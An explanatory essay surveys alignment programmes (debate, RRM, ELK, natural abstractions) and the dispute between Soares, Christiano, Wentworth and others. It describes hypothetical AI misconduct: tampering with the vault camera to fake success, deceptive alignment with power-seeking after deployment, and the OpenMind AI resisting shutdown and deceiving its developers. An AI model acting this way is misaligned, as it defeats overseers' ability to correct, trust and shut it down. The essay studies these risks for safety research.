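# Nate Soares and Steven Byrnes on debate, recursive reward modeling, ELK and natural abstractions

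## The four research programmes and who criticised them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Debate, recursive reward modeling (RRM), eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and natural abstractions are four of the field's better-known programmes. The alignment researchers Steven Byrnes and Nate Soares have argued that work of this kind does not address the hardest part of the problem.

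Byrnes and Soares made their arguments separately. Byrnes wrote the post that names all four programmes, "Why I'm not working on {debate, RRM, ELK, natural abstractions}", published on 10 February 2023. He is a physicist by training and a research fellow at the institute Astera. He works in Boston on the safety of future human-level AI and is particularly interested in the brain's algorithms. Soares, who headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley at the time, had made his case in 2022 in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He reviewed a range of current proposals and argued that the field neglects what he calls the sharp left turn, when an AI's capabilities start to generalise widely but its alignment does not. He discussed natural abstractions at more length in a 2023 review of the research of John Wentworth, who developed the idea.

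### The problem of judging a more knowledgeable system

Most of this work addresses the problem that people cannot reliably judge the output of a system that knows more than they do. This doesn't matter for some tasks. If a person can do a task, an AI can learn by imitating them. A person who can't do a backflip can still recognise one, so developers can train a simulated robot by rating its attempts. But Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, pointed to harder tasks, where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice, so that training rewards whatever looks good.

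In *Writeup*, an account of their work at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compared this to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist has every reason to be lazy and can get away with being wrong. *Writeup* also gives a real example from machine learning, in which an agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip that the human rater saw.

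### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed using a second AI to look for flaws in the first one's answer. Two agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent learns to maximise its own chance of winning. Neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer, because an agent used to facing a strong opponent should open with the answer it can best defend.

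Debate depends on the empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, the best strategy is to be honest and convincing, and proponents hope agents will find this strategy by playing against each other, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself.

Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. A judge who stopped listening here would pick Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange follows one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments, so the judge never hears about the beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. It ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. Similarly,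 a novice at Go can't tell whether AlphaZero's move was good, but can read the final score after two copies of AlphaZero have played the game out.

Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, gives a more exact version of the hope. Here a fast algorithm H takes the place of the human judge, and its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. If H answers q alone, the system can solve only the easy problems in the class P. If an AI proposes an answer x and H checks it, written ∃x H(q, x), the system can solve problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Adding an opponent's reply y gives ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that some answer x survives every objection y. Each further statement adds another quantifier. When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE,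 the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

Counting the primes below a huge number x shows how such a weak judge can do this. Alice states how many primes there are below x and how many there are below x/2. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves is also false, and Bob picks a false one. Alice then splits that half, and Bob again picks a false part, until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to test that number for primality and do some addition and subtraction along the way, yet Alice can be sure of winning only if her total was right.

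Irving and colleagues called this only an analogy, since people are not algorithms and real AI systems do not play optimally. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that identified handwritten digits. It was 59.4% accurate when it saw six random pixels of a digit and 88.9% accurate when two debating agents chose the pixels.

### Recursive reward modeling

RRM builds on ordinary reward modeling, in which a user gives feedback on an AI's behaviour and a separate reward model learns from that feedback what the user wants. The AI learns by trial and error to score well with the reward model. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, liked that this separates what the AI should achieve from how it achieves it. A user who only has to judge results can train an agent to do things the user could never do.

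The case for recursive reward modeling assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it.

Even evaluation becomes too hard when the result is a large piece of machine code, or a new gene in an ecosystem whose effects will take years to appear. To handle such cases, developers train agents recursively. They first train an agent A₁ on work that the user can judge unaided. A₁ then helps the user to judge a more capable agent A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. The helper might summarise large amounts of data, solve a smaller part of the problem that the user has separated out, or interpret the internals of the agent in training. At each step, the helper's task has to be narrower and simpler than that of the agent it helps to judge.

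Leike has since given a short example. One AI proposes a plan, and a second AI names the largest weakness it can find in it. A human decides whether this is a weakness and how serious it is, then judges the plan accordingly. If the verdict is yes or no, this has the same ∃x ∀y logic as a short debate, because the first AI needs a plan x that passes whatever weakness y the second AI raises. Leike acknowledged the similarity but saw the human as closer to the process in RRM. RRM also allows verdicts that come in degrees, and the work being judged need not be text.

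A bigger task needs more kinds of help. Suppose someone wants to train an AI to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would be too slow, so an assistant summarises the plot, checks the grammar, traces how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, but far fewer could write the novel. The user then combines the findings into one judgement, which is used to train the reward model.

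The list of things to check has to be complete, because if the user forgets some aspect of the result, the new agent may push it in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent could draw up the list while another looks for omissions. They left open whether one agent's small mistakes turn into larger mistakes in the next. They argued that if developers can keep those errors within bounds, alignment carries over from each agent to the next, as in a proof by induction.

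### Eliciting latent knowledge

Debate and RRM draw out an AI's knowledge indirectly, by giving another AI a reason to expose it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered a more direct route in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published that December by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). They asked how to train a model to report what it knows even where nobody can check the answer.

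Their running example is an AI that operates the many sensors and actuators of a vault containing a diamond. The AI's core is a predictor that takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions and works out what the camera will show afterwards. People rate these predicted videos, a model learns to imitate the ratings, and the AI searches for actions that lead to a highly rated video. Many of the sequences it considers are far too complicated for a person to follow. Some might swap the diamond for a fake, and others might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one, but the video would look like a success in either case.

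More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, since people would then be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system, and might not keep ahead of it. They started from the idea that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, because otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show once the camera stopped showing the room.

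Developers attach a reporter, a component that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. They train it on simple scenes where people are confident about what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes people cannot follow.

The problem is that this training can produce either of two reporters. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, puts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For instance, the predictor might track what occupies each point in space, and the translator would convert that into a description a person would use, such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that. ARC's *ELK prize results* compares the two in a case where the video shows a diamond that is no longer there. Asked whether the diamond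 is still on the pedestal, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

In the simple scenes used for training, a person's beliefs about what happened would be correct, so both reporters score equally well. If the people labelling the scenes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them. In its announcement of the report, ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

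Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a breaker, who describes a conceivable case in which it fails. In one round the builder penalises reporters that use a lot of the predictor's computation. This seems to favour honesty, because the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has predicted that the robber takes the diamond, whereas the human simulator can answer only once the predictor has also predicted whether the theft will show on camera. The breaker responds with a case in which the robber rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor then first predicts that no viewer will believe there was a theft, and only later predicts whether there will be one, so the dishonest answer takes less computation.

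The standard is deliberately strict, since a solution has to work however training shapes the model's internals. Nothing in the report met it. Christiano put the chance that such a solution is possible at perhaps 50%.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, studies whether an AI and a person are likely to divide the world into the same things, which would bear on any such translation. He explained his approach on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, in the episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*.

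An abstraction, in this sense, is a summary that leaves out nearly everything. A water bottle contains roughly 6 × 10²³ particles, but someone who wants to pick it up needs only six numbers for its position and orientation, and a few more for the lid. A natural abstraction is a summary that many different minds would arrive at, because the structure of the world makes it the useful one.

Wentworth hypothesises that the world contains a broad class of such abstractions, that most of the concepts people use belong to it, and that these abstractions consist mostly of information that is relevant at a distance. He gives a physical reason for the last claim. Things directly affect only what is near them, and noise wipes out most of the detail as their influence spreads. For example, the exact motion of the molecules in a bottle makes no difference across the room, but the bottle's position does.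 He has since formalised these abstractions as "natural latents".

He also argues from how children learn. A baby who sees an apple or two and hears "apple" more or less learns the word. Yet there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort million-bit images into apples and everything else, and finding the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Babies must therefore be born with, or quickly acquire, a strong sense of what kinds of things words are likely to refer to. Natural abstractions would explain where that sense comes from.

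If the hypothesis is right, Wentworth expects that researchers with the right mathematics could look inside a neural network and find human-like concepts. A good theory of abstraction would also make human values easier to describe. People care about trees, windows and trousers, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields, so the theory would rule out most of the things a value could conceivably be about.

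### Which part of alignment each programme addresses

Alignment researchers often divide their problem into outer and inner alignment, which Hubinger (2020) defined in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Outer alignment is the question of whether developers would like a model that really was trying to do what the training rewards. Inner alignment is the question of what guarantees that training produces such a model, and not one that happened to score well while trying to do something else.

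Debate and RRM are proposals about the training signal, so they mainly address outer alignment. Hubinger observed in 2020 that most of the writing on both had focused there. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, wrote that it is not meant to solve robustness problems, such as how a system behaves in conditions unlike its training, and that they expected to need other methods alongside it. Leike and colleagues, who proposed RRM, listed as an open challenge that an agent may misbehave even when its reward function is correct.

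ELK is about access to what a model knows. Its main use would again be in outer alignment, because people who could find out what really happens in a predicted future could reward the AI for that rather than for appearances. Christiano and colleagues expected it to help with inner alignment too. There they worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and seeks power once deployed. Catching such a model resembles choosing between the two reporters, since in both cases developers need some way to make training select an honest system over a dishonest one with the same score.

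Wentworth's programme concerns the match between human and machine concepts, rather than a training signal or a way of questioning a model. The other programmes need this match to some degree. Direct translation is easier if something in the predictor already corresponds to "diamond", and a reward model can learn what a user wants from far less feedback if the AI already has the concepts the user thinks in.

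## Soares's main objection and the dispute over ELK

Soares thinks most alignment research prepares for the wrong stage of AI development. He expects methods that look successful in training to fail once an AI becomes far more capable. He compares solving alignment to mastering a new scientific field, which people have done many times, and doesn't consider it extraordinarily hard. He is pessimistic because hardly anyone is working on the central part of the problem. He described that part in *A central AI alignment problem* in June 2022 and applied the argument to other researchers' plans a month later.

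### The sharp left turn

Taken together, the two posts make roughly this argument:

1. At some point an AI will begin to generalise far beyond its training, well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology.
2. Much of this new ability will come from sources other than the training signal, as many modern human abilities come from culture and textbooks rather than from genes.
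3. Capabilities generalise together, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully.
4. Nothing comparable pulls the AI's goals towards the ones its developers intended.
5. A capable AI has reasons to resist shutdown and correction, whatever its goal.
6. So, by default, alignment that held during training breaks when the AI's capabilities take off.

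Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes, counting the copies in their relatives, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. The apes had no concept of fitness. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and these drives served fitness well enough. Humans later came to understand fitness, but instead of deliberately pursuing it, they invented birth control and went on enjoying good food for its own sake. Meanwhile, their abilities grew far beyond what selection had rewarded, to include the rocket engineering needed to land people on the Moon.

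Soares imagines an AI company, OpenMind, that runs into the same problem. It trains an AI in many games and simulations to pursue goals that the staff describe in English. It teaches the AI to let certain characters remove it from a game, so that it will accept shutdown, and not to strip-mine in Minecraft, so that it will avoid drastic side effects. The AI also learns to answer moral questions well, and OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's capabilities increase rapidly. It still doesn't fool itself into thinking that bad outcomes are unlikely, because accurate beliefs help with any goal. But its training to accept shutdown stops working, because shutdown would keep it from pursuing its goal, and it may now deceive its developers to avoid being shut down.

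None of this requires an AI that rewrites its own code, since humans surpassed other animals with very little control over their own brains. Soares acknowledged that he was summarising his position more than arguing for it.

A reader who later reviewed the June post suggested how the turn might happen inside a neural network. Early in training, the network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly serve the intended goal. Because training favours whatever raises the score, it may replace these rules with a single, more coherent planner. The planner stores its goal differently and can score well with a different goal, so nothing in the training preserves the old one. This conjecture is more specific than Soares's own account, but the reviewer admitted to not having worked on the problem.

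Soares's test case is an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. It simplifies a problem from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of Soares's institute, in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. The strawberry task requires a capable AI, a way to direct it, and a way to make it stop. The diamond task requires only the first two, and diamond is easy to define because it is carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice. But Soares thought researchers had basically no idea how to build such an AI. He thought they could train it to make diamond-like things in many environments, but that after a sharp left turn it would pursue something else. He expected a truthful AI to be harder still, because truthfulness depends on what the listener understands and on which translations of the AI's unfamiliar concepts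 count as manipulation.

Readers disagreed about the diamond case. One proposed training the AI in simulated worlds with different subatomic physics, so that it had to learn a concept of diamond that survives changes in its understanding of matter. Another answered that a deceptive AI could behave well until training ended. A third expected ordinary training to be enough for diamond, because the concept is so natural, but not for something as fragile as human values.

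### Why Soares expects ELK to fail

In his survey of research plans, Soares discusses ELK and natural abstractions, but not debate or recursive reward modeling.

Soares presents the case for ELK through an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, because Christiano was on vacation when Soares last tried to understand it. In this version, developers train a reporter alongside the AI from the start to warn them as soon as the AI begins to contemplate deception. A third system then uses the reporter's knowledge to draw out the bad behaviour, so that further training can remove it. The hope is that if gradient descent, the usual method of training a network by many small adjustments, can create an intelligent system, it can also create a decoder for it.

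Soares sees two problems. If the AI gained its new abilities by some means other than gradient descent, developers may not be able to use gradient descent to remove the bad behaviour, at least not quickly. The AI's concepts may also become unreadable to the reporter. He imagines scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. They decode the visual cortex, and their tools work well up to the primates. Then one species invents its own internal language and many abstract concepts, and the scientists can't decode its thoughts about topology. A reporter might likewise fail just as the AI's abilities jump.

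Soares argues that a more capable reporter wouldn't solve this. It would have to understand an alien mind, and the first AIs able to do that might be ones that had already taken a sharp left turn. If the reporter had taken one too, developers would need some way to keep it honest, which is the original problem of building a truthful AI. Soares concludes that the plan avoids the hard part of the problem by assuming that capabilities will grow mostly through slow gradient descent.

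### Christiano's demand for concrete failures

Christiano replied in the comments on Soares's post that the argument was too vague to guide research. In his view, Soares had described new ways for an AI to gain capabilities without explaining why existing alignment methods couldn't handle them. Christiano wanted to know what computation the AI would be running, why it would keep tracking reality in unfamiliar conditions, and why a reporter wouldn't do the same. When he worked through particular cases, he saw no fatal problem.

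Christiano considered four possibilities. An AI might search internally for good plans or hypotheses. Patterns of thought that gain influence inside it might spread by a kind of natural selection. It might reason about how to think better, or it might adopt new algorithms that bring their own risks. Developers can't align an internal search directly, so training has to give the AI a reason to align it. An aligned search also has to be about as easy to learn as an unaligned one. Christiano tentatively thought that ARC's methods would meet the first condition if they worked at all, and he saw no reason in principle why the second should be hard to meet.

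He relied partly on the AI itself to stay aligned when it redesigns its own thinking. He argued that it will try to do so if developers have kept it aligned so far. He thought the evolution analogy supported this, because if people had cared about how much human DNA there is in the universe, they would have shaped their culture to produce more of it. He accepted that an AI might try to stay aligned and fail, but thought developers should treat this like the alignment problems that future humans may face, and set the AI up to solve it.

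This reply depends on the AI having the right goal before its capabilities take off, which is a large part of what Soares doubts. The apes in his analogy had drives that happened to serve fitness, but they never cared about fitness itself.

Christiano also rejected Soares's picture of the reporter as a second AI trying to decode the first. ARC usually considers a single step of gradient descent, assumes that a good reporter exists before the step, and asks how to find a good one after it. The reporter therefore changes along with the model. On this account, warning about unreadable concepts amounts to saying that ELK might be unsolvable, or that capabilities might grow by some route other than gradient descent.

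Another commenter described how a sharp left turn could happen between two steps of gradient descent. A model might think, learn and plan for the equivalent of a billion seconds before the next training step adjusted it, and could change a great deal in that time. A method that updates the reporter only at each training step would then have to handle everything that had happened since the previous step.

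Wentworth challenged the demand for concreteness. He argued that the hard part may be finding a faithful, concrete statement of a problem. If so, researchers who work only on what they can already state will never find one. He thought that when several plans fail in ways that feel similar, researchers should try to work out what the failures have in common. He compared Christiano's attitude to refusing to form any view of an updated covid vaccine until a large clinical trial has finished.

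Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant examples of particular plans that fail because of the problem, not anything formal. He said researchers could give such examples for deceptive alignment, or for debates that fail because human judges are exploitable, but had none for the sharp left turn because existing plans fail for more basic reasons. He compared his approach to that of a cryptographer who fixes a known way of intercepting messages while a sceptic complains that the real difficulty is that security is hard. A short response, apparently from Wentworth, accepted most of this. Elsewhere in the discussion, Wentworth still maintained that Christiano's approach ignored a whole class of useful evidence.

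### Whether ELK was supposed to solve this problem

Another ELK researcher wrote that Soares had misunderstood ELK's purpose. In this researcher's view, ELK was an ingredient for outer alignment, while the sharp left turn was roughly an inner alignment problem. Even if capabilities grew smoothly with every training step, developers would still be rewarding powerful AIs for tasks that favour taking power from humans, so the problem ELK addresses would remain. The researcher added that ARC needed honest answers to only a narrow set of questions, enough to judge whether an action would have good consequences. ARC was not relying on ELK to ask an AI whether it was being deceptive, the researcher wrote, because the AI might not know.

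A reply to this comment pointed out that a sharp left turn could still make ELK fail, by stopping a system from generalising from questions people can answer to questions they can't. ELK depends on this generalisation, so it must still work after a sharp left turn even if it was never meant to prevent one. Christiano and colleagues had also called ELK central to aligning powerful machine-learning systems, so it was reasonable for Soares to ask whether it would. Soares wrote that solving the problem he focused on was necessary but not sufficient, and he endorsed work on other real problems.

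The format of his survey made such misunderstandings likely. Soares wrote most of it as dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers, and showed only a few of these to the researchers they portrayed. One reader said they would be embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases instead of quoting what researchers had written. Another replied that checking every section of such a broad survey would have taken too much effort, and asked whether anyone had felt misrepresented.

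The ELK researcher wasn't the only one to dispute how Soares had described their work. Wentworth said he didn't spend most of his time on what Soares's imaginary version of him described. An author of a paper on truthful AI said that training for truthfulness was never a complete plan for the central alignment problems. Soares had apologised in advance for mistakes of this kind. He had written one section using real quotations from the researchers, but decided that doing the same for the others wasn't worth the delay.

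### How likely a sharp left turn is

Soares had merged two sceptics, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, into one imaginary opponent who calls him overconfident. Ngo agreed that this was his complaint. He gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20% and considered many other possibilities plausible. He was also unsure how far beyond human level an AI would be when it took a sharp left turn, which might leave researchers more room than Soares expected. But he wanted more people to work on the possibility that the problem is hard, and the case for doing so is strong even at 20%. He and Soares could therefore largely agree about priorities despite giving different odds.

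Shah thought a sharp left turn unlikely and was mostly trying to solve alignment for other scenarios. He took Soares to believe that advanced capabilities have roughly one natural structure, which nearly any sufficiently capable AI will end up with. Shah thought that if several structures are possible, stronger oversight during training could change which one an AI acquires. In his survey, Soares answers this kind of doubt by saying that the problem may be easy, but that nobody will solve it unless people try. That is a reason to work on the problem, but it doesn't make a sharp left turn more probable.

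Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, attacked the evolution analogy. Evolution shaped a person's goals only indirectly, through the brain's learning process and reward circuitry, which produced the goals over a lifetime of experience. Pope therefore thought that developers should look mainly at how individual people acquire their values. In his judgement, he gave about 66% of the weight to the comparison with individual people, about 4% to the comparison with evolution, and the remaining 30% to other evidence, including economics and existing results in machine learning.

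The two comparisons lead to very different expectations. In Pope's example, someone who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't wipe out dogs after gaining enormous power. He concluded that greater capability doesn't by itself make a mind's values unrecognisable, although some people would ruin themselves by recklessly modifying their minds. The example gives some hope that learned values can last, but developers would still have to get an AI to learn the right ones.

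Another commenter questioned the comparison between an AI's new abilities and human culture. Genes pass on little of what an animal learns, so culture gave humans a second way to accumulate knowledge. The commenter saw no clear equivalent of this bottleneck in large language models. If there is none, human history is weaker evidence that an AI's abilities will come mostly from outside its training.

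Soares had accepted that AI developers have one advantage over natural selection, which is that they can foresee the problem and adjust their training. In his survey of research plans, he largely explains why he didn't expect the proposed adjustments to be enough.

Soares also said in advance which evidence wouldn't change his mind. He expected AIs to improve on various measures of alignment before a sharp left turn, so a language model learning to answer moral questions as well as other questions would be little evidence either way. Chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he saw no reason to think that a more intelligent chimp would be more likely to give up its hunger once it understood genetic fitness. A technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his view, as could an AI that passed important capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he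 couldn't specify these thresholds beforehand.

Soares called it inconvenient that his view predicts so little further warning. This makes his argument hard to refute or support by studying how well a model behaves. If a model's good behaviour fails in a new setting, that failure is weak evidence for his argument unless the model's capabilities have also begun to generalise in the way he describes.

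### ARC's work since the dispute

In his exchange with Wentworth, Christiano described ARC as writing algorithms to solve ELK and looking for cases where they do the wrong thing. The algorithms used heuristic arguments, which give reasoned estimates without the certainty of a proof. ARC has since built a broader programme on this idea. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of ARC's researchers describes a plan to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

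Ordinary testing is a poor guide to rare behaviour, because a model may never misbehave in the samples developers see. ARC wants to work from the model's internal structure instead, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The researcher illustrates the difference with a problem about prime factors. Every whole number up to 2³⁰ gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Someone who samples m numbers would add up their scores and divide by m, which assumes that the unseen numbers resemble the sample. ARC's kind of estimator starts from a guess of zero and treats each number's score as unrelated to the others. It corrects this guess only for the numbers it has checked, so it divides the same total by 2³⁰.

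This second estimate could be badly wrong if the scores are related. In that case, ARC expects the pattern to have an explanation, which researchers could give to the estimator as advice. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any kind of model, some estimator of this sort does at least as well as sampling, on average over random models of that kind. ARC already has an algorithm that beats sampling for a simple type of neural network with random weights.

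A trained model isn't random, so the estimator also needs information about the structure that training has added. ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this problem.

The plan is to find the structure by watching the model throughout training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond how it responds to inputs. If a model's weights could hide its workings this way, inspecting the finished model might be hopeless. Watching the training avoids this difficulty, but it works best if the dangerous capabilities arise during training, an assumption Soares questioned.

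The part of the agenda closest to ELK is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would let developers check whether an output looks good for the right reasons. In the vault example, it would flag a video that shows a diamond only because of tampering. The researcher expects a working version would solve deceptive alignment, but can't explain how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. ARC has mostly set the method aside while it tries to understand why models perform well.

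## Soares on natural abstractions

In his 2022 survey, Soares welcomed Wentworth's work as an attempt to solve the actual problem. But in March 2023, after studying the theory closely, he called its technical ideas oversold and underwhelming.

Soares's 2022 verdict was about Wentworth's aim. After a sharp left turn, an AI may think in concepts that nobody gave it. If the world determines which concepts are useful, researchers might still be able to recognise the AI's concepts and keep track of them as its understanding changes. Soares saw doing so as the first step towards directing an AI at a concept that people choose. But even in 2022, he guessed that Wentworth was wrong to expect the objectivity of concepts to let people understand an alien mind. He was also dismayed that Wentworth seemed to be using the unfinished theory mainly to describe human values.

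### The hope Soares shares

In his 2023 review, Soares explains the appeal of natural abstractions with a box of gas. Someone measures the particles at the start and has to predict the velocity of particle 57 a long time later. They could simulate every collision if they had perfect measurements and enough computing power. Otherwise, the collisions magnify the errors until the measurements are useless, and the best prediction left is a standard probability distribution that depends only on the average energy per particle. A superintelligence could do no better, so it too would need the concept of energy or something equivalent.

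The hope is that "tree" and "window" are a little like energy. If so, researchers might be able to find these concepts inside an AI, tell them apart from similar ones, or train the AI to acquire them. Soares had the same idea independently some years earlier. He mainly hoped to use it to shape an AI's concepts, and he credits Wentworth with seeing that researchers might also use the theory to recognise them.

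Energy stays useful because physics conserves it, but this isn't true of objects like windows, so Wentworth needed a looser requirement. Soares took this to mean that someone could infer the information from the surroundings. For example, a thermometer touches only a few particles of a gas but gives the temperature of all of it. Similarly, a person who forgot everything about one window could guess a good deal about its height and tint from other windows. Soares found this interesting but worried that it was circular, since the person must already know which objects are windows.

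### Natural latents and the coin example

Wentworth's current definition, the natural latent, came after the review, but it makes the older theorems easier to follow. Suppose a system has two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain both. It is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. **Mediation:** given Λ, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
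2. **Redundancy:** each part alone nearly determines Λ, so Λ ≈ f₁(X₁) and Λ ≈ f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose a coin of unknown bias is flipped in two batches of 1,000. Someone who sees 700 heads in the first batch will expect about 700 in the second, so the batches are not independent. But if they already know the bias, they learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. They can also estimate the bias from either batch alone to within about √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016, which is one standard error for a fair coin. The bias is therefore very nearly a natural latent. With batches of ten flips, the error would be about 0.16, and the bias would be much further from being a natural latent.

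Either condition is easy to meet on its own. The exact sequence of heads and tails in the first batch mediates between the batches, but nobody could recover it from the second batch. Anyone could recover a constant from either batch, but conditioning on it leaves the batches as dependent as before.

Together, the conditions allow essentially only one latent. Suppose two minds make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but one uses the latent Λ and the other uses Γ, and both latents meet the conditions exactly. Then Γ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Γ, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so Γ is constant given Λ. This means Λ determines Γ, and by the same argument Γ determines Λ.

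Wentworth's programme has since developed this into a theory of translation. *Natural Latents* (2025) shows that one agent is guaranteed to be able to express its latent in terms of another's if and only if the two conditions hold. The guarantee also means that if an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, its natural latents over those parts will have a counterpart in a new theory that explains how the parts interact. This is directly relevant to Soares's interest in concepts that survive as an AI learns more.

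### The theorems Soares examined

Soares was working from older results. He had questioned Wentworth about them at length, including on a trip together that airline problems extended to about 36 hours.

One theorem concerned an infinite set of variables. Draw a value for each, pick one variable at random, redraw it given the values of all the others, and repeat. Let F(X) stand for everything about the original values that this process preserves. Wentworth claimed that F(X) contains all the information that matters far away. Formally, for any finite-entropy function f(X) and any infinite sequence of distinct variables from the set,

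MI(f(X); X_σ(k), X_σ(k+1), … | F(X)) → 0 as k → ∞,

where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Once F(X) is known, any other fact about the system becomes useless for predicting variables far enough along the sequence.

Soares didn't doubt that the theorem was true, but he objected that it held only for infinitely many variables, and there are only finitely many windows. He also constructed an example in which the mutual information in the infinite case was not the limit of its values in larger and larger finite cases, so the theorem couldn't serve even as an approximation for finite cases. He considered this fatal to the theorem as it stood, although he thought somebody could probably repair it.

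In an infinite series of coin flips, redrawing one flip doesn't change the overall proportion of heads, so the process preserves the coin's bias. In a series of 2,000 flips, each redraw can shift the proportion by 1/2,000. Enough redraws erase all trace of the original proportion, so F(X) ends up empty even though the original 2,000 flips were good evidence of the bias.

The other theorem generalises the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, a classical result in statistics. It involves a hidden parameter Θ and a summary G of the data that keeps everything relevant to Θ. For the coin, Θ is the bias and G is the number of heads, which compresses 1,000 flips into one number. The theorem shows that if a small G exists, most of the system follows a convenient type of probability distribution.

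Soares wanted to know why the world so often permits small summaries, but the theorem assumed that it does. A small parameter Θ does not guarantee a small summary G, though Wentworth had been reasoning as if it did. For example, the centre of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, can be its only unknown parameter, yet no short list of numbers captures everything a sample reveals about that centre. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap and that he had kept confusing Θ with G.

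Soares complained more broadly that Wentworth's claims in English went well beyond his theorems. Soares's clearest example was an argument from another part of Wentworth's research, that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents because markets sometimes pass up guaranteed gains. For example, an alien offers a trade in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. It then offers the reverse, and Bob refuses. Had they accepted both trades, each would have been $2 better off. Soares pointed out that capable traders would see this and agree in advance to accept both. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation.

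Another researcher, who regularly asked Wentworth about his progress, never felt misled, because Wentworth had always described the mathematics as tentative. Soares had heard the same caveats and still thought the results were oversold. Wentworth accepted part of the criticism, saying that his estimate of how widely the theory applied was at its highest when Soares questioned him, and that he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be.

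Finally, Soares thought that even if every theorem were repaired, two minds could think entirely in natural abstractions and have few in common. He expected that a definition loose enough to include windows would include many other things, and that which of them a mind used would depend on its architecture, training and goals. He was therefore much less hopeful than Wentworth about using naturalness to describe human values, but on balance he was still enthusiastic about the research direction.

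### The critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner

Soares considered another critique from the same month better than his own. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) separated two claims that readers often treated as one: that many minds learn similar abstractions, and that these abstractions consist of information stored redundantly in the world. They wrote out full proofs of two of Wentworth's theorems and found that no theorem yet supported the claim about minds.

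They shared Soares's concern about infinite limits. Wentworth's telephone theorem describes information passing down a chain of variables, as in the children's game. Each step can only lose information about the start, so the amount left must eventually level off, and whatever survives indefinitely is perfectly conserved. But a gear's speed of rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away and is lost in noise in another galaxy. Most useful abstractions also disappear with distance, and the theorem describes only what remains in the infinite limit.

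Chan and colleagues also showed that the definitions depend on how one describes the system. Suppose two particles are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Either particle's position then reveals the sign of both, so the sign is redundant. But one could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre of mass then reveals the sign, so the sign is no longer redundant.

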